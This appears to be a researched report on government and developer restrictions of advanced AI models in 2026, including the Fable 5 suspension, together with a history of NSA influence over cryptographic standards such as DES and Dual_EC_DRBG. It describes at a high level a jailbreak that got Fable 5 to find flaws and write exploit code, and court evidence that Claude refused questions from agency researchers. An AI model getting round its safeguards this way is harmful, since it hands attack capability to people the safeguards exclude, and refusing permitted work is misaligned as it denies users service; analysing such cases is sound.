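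Intel replied that it had told only companies that could help fix the flaw, and that it knew of no attacks. Limiting disclosure to those companies made sense in the first months, when a leak would have given attackers a flaw that nobody could fix. The case for secrecy was much weaker by December, when the large companies had patches almost ready and smaller ones needed time to plan. A few weeks' notice would have helped government defenders and smaller cloud companies considerably, but it would also have raised the risk of a leak.

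### The advantage of going first

Trusted partners get a commercial advantage as well as safer products. The first Glasswing members included the three largest cloud companies and two leading sellers of security software, all of which could use the model to improve their products while smaller competitors could not buy it. Because developers and officials select the partners, a company with good contacts probably has a better chance of being chosen.

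Private repair services can favour large customers too. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell fixes flaws in open-source software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Visa and other financial firms as early adopters. FOSS Force's *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only the financial industry could use Lightwell's clearinghouse at first. The service shares applicable fixes with the open-source projects, so others benefit. But paying customers can get repairs for the old versions they still run, while a small water utility running the same versions may go without them.

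The argument for starting with large suppliers is that their repairs reach everyone who updates the software. Anyone who updated Firefox got Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos. When a bank repairs software that only it uses, its customers are safer, but the public gains far less. A developer with few places to offer should therefore give priority to the makers of widely used software, including small volunteer projects, over large companies that mainly want to check their own systems.

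It is harder to judge how long the restriction should last. Alex Stamos, a security expert quoted by Platformer, described an optimistic scenario in which models are just past human ability and a huge but finite number of flaws remain to be found. In that case, defenders could fix many of the worst flaws during a few months of restricted access. But if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need early access every time, and the same companies could stay ahead of their competitors permanently.

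Mythos Preview gave defenders only a short head start. The open-weight Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. With wider access to the model, defenders would have found more flaws, but software maintained by volunteers would probably have benefited more from extra people to check reports and write patches.

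## When the US government stopped or narrowed a release

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra on their own initiative. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold a new model from the public. Both companies had shown officials their models beforehand.

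### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use, with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. When the company released both models on 9 June, it warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

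Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of the safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously.

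Unnamed officials are the main source for what happened next. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which relays other press reports, says that officials consulted the NSA about the finding and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

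The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours the company shut off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

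Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had restored it to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and foreign partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who got the model after lifting the legal restriction.

They also obtained promises from Anthropic to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, help write standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick warned he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Better-placed outlets do not seem to have reported this warning.

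### What Amazon found

The government's case became public largely through David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Officials at first described their source only as a trusted partner. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold) reported that the partner was Amazon and that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon was the source.

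On 12 June Anthropic described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Officials worried about cyberattacks would have cared most about the exploit code.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, including its own Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. It reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration.

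Anthropic's explanation depends on how its filters work. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic had made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. It argues that Amazon's technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the filters blocked out of caution. But Anthropic itself describes searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, and writing an exploit is even closer to what the filters are meant to prevent, so "minor" may be a slight understatement.

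The comparison with other models is also incomplete. It suggests that Amazon's researchers could have got the same results from other models, but it cannot show how much a skilled attacker could have extracted from Fable 5 with the same technique, which is what officials needed to know. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but outsiders have no independent evidence of this.

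| Claim | Who made it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon | Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein | Officials mention an NSA review, but no NSA assessment appears to be public |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein | Unnamed officials say that Amodei asked for time and made no commitment |
| Other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit | Anthropic | None appears to be public |
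| A new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the figure is Anthropic's |
| CAISI considers both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | CAISI does not appear to have published its view |

If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. The new filter may also have changed less than the 99 per cent figure suggests. When it blocks a request, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so either the original danger was small or the filter left much of it in place.

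### Deemed exports, and why the service closed to everyone

An export control is a legal power to require a licence before someone sends a technology abroad. It can also apply within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a German colleague in the same office, American law may treat this as an export to Germany, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

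The Commerce Department usually changes export-control rules publicly, after inviting comments. To act faster, it can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the tool was familiar, but that no earlier use was as broad as the Anthropic directive. The public could read the directive only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

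In theory, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company can block internet addresses from a particular country, but someone using an address in Chicago may not be American. Many people also use a model through their employer's software, so Anthropic might see only one account belonging to an American bank, even if some of the employees using it are foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the rule could cover internal tools and automated agents that pass foreign employees' requests to the model.

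Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make the order's effects more visible. But Anthropic could hardly have checked the nationality of hundreds of millions of users over a weekend, which is enough to explain the shutdown. Applied to staff, the order could also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the flaw that worried the government.

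Lawyers have questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The rule therefore applies much more clearly to Anthropic's engineers, who may handle the weights, than to customers.

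The department could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the regulations exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though experts can sometimes recover the source code from them. Rozenshtein's better argument for the government is that an answer explaining how to attack a network might itself be controlled technology. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

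The letter's stated legal basis also matched the restriction poorly. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to citizens of every country. He also relied on a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law clearly covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

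### GPT-5.6: thirteen days with selected partners

OpenAI had already described GPT-5.6 to the government when officials asked it to limit the launch. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 26 June the company gave the model to about 20 partners that the government had approved. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, however, quotes OpenAI as saying only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

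Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* that extensive safety testing is "not a bad idea", but that he does not like "the government picking the customers". The company wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept useful tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad. It had agreed to the limit because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

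The public evidence for the restriction comes mostly from OpenAI. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* relays the company's claim that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack. Sol did not assemble a complete attack by itself, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk below the company's critical level. The restriction also applied to Luna, the cheapest version, which suggests that officials or OpenAI did not tailor it closely to the danger.

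OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first American frontier model to clear a government access process. The process did not quite match Executive Order 14409, which does not let officials decide how long the public must wait once trusted partners have a model.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

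When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government, the Pentagon. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designation lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from work its contractors do for it. Officials normally reserve it for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and had reportedly never publicly applied it to an American company before (News Anyway, 2026).

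Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a statute about sabotage by an "adversary". The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The court has permanently barred the government from enforcing it.

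On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge would have required malice.

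The difference between the statutes explains much of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court found that the cause was the failed contract negotiation. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed this. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The full court does not appear to have ruled on Anthropic's request yet.

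### How voluntary is cooperation?

Section 3 of the June order rules out mandatory licensing, but when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" supports the critics who say that licensing exists in practice. Washenko (2026) reached the same conclusion when OpenAI limited its launch, writing "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

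A request is truly voluntary only if a company can refuse it without being much worse off. Requests for testing seem to meet that standard, though the evidence is limited. Meta held out until at least June and is not known to have suffered more than some bad publicity. Officials may have been patient because Meta's models worried them less.

Requests about the release itself are different. According to the officials, they asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, did not get a commitment, and imposed the export controls shortly afterwards. OpenAI's executives knew how that request had ended when the officials approached them later that month. Both companies had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, so a sudden shutdown could have driven away investors as well as customers. OpenAI could not have regarded refusal as safe, though it may also have sincerely thought a short delay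 was sensible.

Anthropic's new promises deserve the same caution, because nobody can tell how freely it made them. On 30 June it offered the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered most of this anyway, but it drew up the offer while its best models were offline or restricted.

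The Pentagon dispute adds to the pressure, although it concerned a contract rather than a test. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the appeals court's ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. There is no public proof that Lutnick acted for the same reasons as Hegseth, but a rival developer would still notice that the government shut down the models of the company that had refused the Pentagon.

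### The case for stepping in

Officials had to act on what they knew on 12 June. Anthropic itself described the model under Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. Only safeguards kept a very large number of people from using those abilities, and a credible company had just got past some of those safeguards. A successful attack on a hospital or a power grid could do irreversible damage, whereas most customers could work with an older model for a while. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out this reasoning from the point of view of an export lawyer, who would stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later.

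The government may also have had intelligence that it could not share, for example about a foreign group trying to exploit Fable 5. It asked for a voluntary withdrawal before issuing an order, and it eased its restrictions in stages as the safeguards improved. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

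This is a good argument for a suspension of several days but a weaker one for nineteen, because officials had time in the second week to compare Fable 5 with other models and publish at least a summary of their reasons. Nationality was also a crude test of who was dangerous, since the order did not bar an American criminal from using Fable 5 but did bar a Canadian repairing a hospital's network. If models such as GPT-5.5 could do the same work, as Anthropic claims, withdrawing only Fable 5 gave very little protection.

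The GPT-5.6 request is easier to defend because it delayed a launch and did not take away a product that businesses had already built into their systems. Selected partners could use the model in the meantime, much as they had used Mythos Preview under a restriction Anthropic chose itself. The main fault was that officials set no public criteria for choosing the partners or ending the delay.

### What the earlier testing had settled

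The tests before launch gave useful evidence that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would be hard to find. They did not rule out narrower weaknesses, and Anthropic had not claimed they did. Thousands of hours of testing can miss a weakness that another team finds in three days, particularly when a model is new and a request can be phrased in countless ways.

Early access for defenders might not have exposed the problem either. Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so their work could reveal little about the filters on Fable 5. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in the public version. For partners to catch such problems, a developer has to give them early access to the protected version as well.

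The testers and Anthropic also had not publicly agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer should delay or withdraw a model. Anthropic treated a narrow jailbreak as an expected defect that it could fix while people kept using Fable 5, but officials treated this one as grounds for withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could obtain the technique.

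Such a scale would have helped in June, but the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high bar for withdrawal. It also would not have settled the main factual dispute between Anthropic and the government, which was how much the jailbreak added to existing tools. Settling that required someone independent of Anthropic to try the same tasks on other models. CAISI had the staff and access to do this, and it belongs to the department that sent the letter. It is not publicly known whether Lutnick asked for CAISI's view before he signed the letter.

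## Cryptography: secret consultation from the 1970s to December 2026

Officials cited an NSA review when they moved against Fable 5 but do not appear to have published it, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust it without reading it. Users of encryption have faced similar choices since the 1970s. The NSA has long employed many of the world's best codebreakers, and companies and standards bodies have consulted it privately about the codes that everyone else uses. The agency's advice made one of those codes much stronger in one respect, but it also appears to have put a back door into another.

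A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret number that controls the scrambling. Designers assume that attackers know the procedure, so the cipher's safety depends on the key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, publicly asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau, which had little expertise in codebreaking, asked the NSA to assess it. The NSA also advised IBM privately. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks adopted it too.

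DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and looks up the result in eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. The bureau published the tables, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. Some academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. They also thought the 56-bit key was too short, since IBM's earlier cipher Lucifer had used up to 128 bits.

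In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. It also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made the decisions itself. Thomas Johnson's internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, which the agency later partly declassified, adds that the NSA had wanted a 48-bit key and that 56 bits was a compromise. Both accounts can be true. IBM may have agreed freely to the shorter key, even though the NSA also had to read foreign messages and had an obvious interest in a key that a rich government could find by brute force.

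Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained the S-boxes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 his team knew of the attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the victim's system encrypt pairs of texts that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes from round to round. Poor S-boxes make some changes much more common than others, and the attacker can use these patterns to find the key. IBM chose S-boxes that suppress the patterns. After talks with the NSA, it kept its criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

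The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. Two years later they described an attack on full DES that needed about 2^47 chosen plaintexts. They also calculated how DES would have fared with random S-boxes. Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, published a different method, linear cryptanalysis, in 1993.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Number | Volume of text |
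|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | One or two texts with known contents | Up to 2^56 keys | A few bytes |
| Differential attack on DES | Chosen texts | About 2^47 | 1,100 terabytes |
| Linear attack on DES | Texts with known contents | About 2^43 | 70 terabytes |
| Differential attack, random S-boxes | Chosen texts | About 2^21 | 17 megabytes |

IBM's tables therefore made the differential attack about 67 million times more demanding than random tables would have. An attacker would have had to choose 1,100 terabytes of text and get the victim to encrypt it all under a single key. Sending that much over a fast business line of the early 1990s, at 1.5 megabits a second, would have taken about 190 years.

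The S-boxes gave no protection against someone who tried every key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two critics at Stanford, estimated in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977) that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try all 2^56 keys in about 20 hours. The bureau considered this unrealistic. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tried roughly a quarter of the keys, at about 90 billion a second. It would have needed up to six and a half years to find a 64-bit key.

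The secrecy about the S-boxes protected DES users, because DES already resisted the attack IBM was hiding, but it left users of other ciphers exposed. The Japanese company NTT published the FEAL cipher in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later broke its eight-round version with fewer than 2,000 chosen texts. NTT's designers might have avoided the weakness if they had known what IBM knew in 1974.

The length of the DES key was public, so critics could warn from the start that it was too short. They could not show that the NSA had pushed for an even shorter key, which would have helped them argue that its advice was self-interested. When NIST replaced DES, it held an open competition and required designers to explain their choices. In 2000 it chose the winner, now the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA commented on the candidates and later approved AES for top secret information.

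### Reviewing academic papers before publication

In the late 1970s the NSA also began to worry about academics. Diffie and Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The idea made cryptography an exciting subject at universities. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that its members might break arms-export law by publishing or presenting such work.

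The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. He could have gone to prison for discussing his invention. His university protested, and officials lifted the order within about two months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then publicly asked for a dialogue with researchers.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's chief lawyer. In its February 1981 report, the group rejected a compulsory scheme and recommended a voluntary one on a trial basis. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts before publication, reply promptly and explain any objections as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee,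 with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from a list the council supplied. The committee could only advise, and authors and journals remained free to publish.

Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would discourage good researchers and slow work that banks and ordinary citizens needed to protect their data. He also thought restraint was futile because foreign academics would publish anyway, and said the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of others. The FEAL episode supports his point about foreign academics. Two Israeli academics rediscovered the attack IBM had kept secret and published it without American permission, and later designers learned from their papers how to resist it.

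The scheme was much milder than Davida had feared. Many researchers ignored it, and those who took part seem to have received few objections. The NSA sometimes helped researchers. In 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, who had already lectured about their invention abroad. Susan Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988) describes how the NSA helped get the order lifted.

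Companies were less free to ignore the agency because they needed its goodwill for exports. In 1989 Xerox showed the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and the programmer John Gilmore posted one online. Within two years Biham and Shamir had published an attack on one of the ciphers, Khafre. If the paper had stayed secret, customers might have bought a product with a weakness that no outsider could look for.

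### The encryption export review

Until the end of 1996, the United States treated most encryption products as munitions. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's judgement. Under a 1992 arrangement, software with 40-bit keys could get quick approval. Companies such as Netscape therefore sold a browser with weaker encryption abroad than in the United States. The machine that broke DES could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

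The limit was public, but it still harmed users, some long after it ended. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers and websites into using old export-grade keys. Programmers had left support for those keys in their software for 15 years after most of the restrictions were lifted, and many of the affected websites were American.

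In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption export controls from the State Department, began to allow exports of strong encryption after a technical review. Under the version of this review that still exists, companies can classify most ordinary products themselves. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment or those with unpublished ciphers, a company must answer detailed technical questions and send a copy to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. If officials do not object, it can rely on a licence exception after 30 days, though sales to some foreign government customers still require a licence.

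A company that files a complete request on 1 March can start exporting on 31 March, unless officials pause the countdown. If they spend ten days waiting for an answer from the company, the date moves to 10 April. The company can sell the product in the United States in the meantime, so the wait is much less burdensome than the 30 days of Executive Order 14409, which come before even American partners receive a model. However, the export review is compulsory, and officials can refuse permission.

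Companies know what they must submit and what happens if officials do nothing. That is a considerable improvement on the old licensing system, under which they often could not tell why the NSA objected. But the agency still receives a description of how a product encrypts data, and customers cannot see whether the agency uses it only to decide on exports. They have to trust the product's design, which is easier if the product uses ciphers that outsiders have examined.

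### Dual_EC_DRBG

Even a perfect cipher fails if an attacker can predict the key. Computers make keys with random-number generators, and in 2006 NIST published a standard containing four of them. The NSA had promoted one, Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was far slower than the others.

This generator uses elliptic curves, where two points can be "added" to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a number s means adding together s copies of P. Computing sP is easy, but finding s from P and sP is believed to be extremely hard on a well-chosen curve. Much of the internet's security depends on that difficulty.

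Dual_EC_DRBG has two fixed points, P and Q, and a secret number s called its state. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next state. Suppose that whoever chose the points kept a number d for which P = dQ. From the output, that person can work out sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result reveals the generator's next state and therefore all its later output. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, but this leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

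A designer could have avoided suspicion by deriving Q from a published number through a public procedure, so that nobody could plausibly know d. In 2004, NIST's John Kelsey asked where Q had come from. According to emails that NIST later released, someone working on the standard replied that the NSA had "kyboshed" such a procedure and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST still published the standard with the NSA's points.

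Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of building it, and NIST kept the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly installing a back door.

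The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because nobody outside the government has produced d. The NSA insisted on points it would not explain, prevented a simple remedy and paid a company that used the result. In 2014, outside advisers told NIST that it should consult the NSA but be free to reject its advice.

The network company Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that Q with their own, which would have let them use the back door to decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper announced the intrusion only in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed it in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016).

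The NSA had also withheld the reasons for the numbers in DES, but outsiders could attack the S-boxes and measure their strength. No test could have shown whether somebody possessed d. A standards body can reasonably keep an attack secret for a time if its cipher already resists it, but it has no comparable excuse for accepting unexplained numbers that could hide a master key.

### The warnings of December 2026

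On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break today's public-key encryption if someone built a large enough one. As a further reason for haste, the agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems already in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

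The NSA called this, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But NSA officials wrote in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, issued the same day, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

The two descriptions differ in tone but do not contradict each other. An attack might work only on a few expensive targets, or need another year of development. Either would matter to an agency that guards military secrets but would not immediately endanger most people. The NSA also has to consider messages already sent, because foreign governments are storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Upgrading a network does not protect messages that have already been copied.

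#### What officials left unnamed

By 3 December, officials had not said which companies made the discoveries, which systems were affected or how much an attack would cost. Cryptography developer Filippo Valsorda called the NSA's statement "not business as usual" in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

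The NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that Valsorda reads this as a possible reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, notably P-256 and Curve25519. His reading is plausible but far from certain, because the NSA does not currently approve any of the listed methods for national security systems and may simply have been enforcing its existing rules. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, told Cybernews (*No longer a drill*) that claims of broken 256-bit curves remain a hypothesis.

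Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, went further, writing that people should assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the other main kind of public-key encryption, was affected. The guidance gives some reason to doubt this about RSA, because it allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where operators cannot upgrade yet. The NSA would be unlikely to suggest that for sensitive systems if it knew of a practical attack. Smaller RSA keys may be less safe.

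Prince, at least, knew something the public did not. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote in a post quoted in *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026). The day before, he had told Nolan that such results would have to be shared carefully with critical parties before publication.

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement that "strongly" supported the government's guidance and promised to help organisations follow it. Cybernews also lists SpaceX, but Arab News and Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* name only the other eight. Several of these companies employ excellent cryptographers, so their support makes a false alarm less likely. It is weaker evidence of how serious the discovery is, since they had good reasons to recommend post-quantum cryptography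 anyway.

#### Anthropic's published result

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery.

Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find its main result, a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company had already published two cryptographic results in July, on the proposed signature scheme HAWK and on a reduced version of AES. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, neither result required changes to software in use.

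Anthropic sent the November results to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing them. Some of the cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that several members received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The arrangement resembles the voluntary review of 1981, except that independent experts also saw the work and could publish their own assessment.

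They concluded that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning it appears as a problem grows. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the number of operations it needs grows roughly as n^(c log n), where c is a constant. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions.

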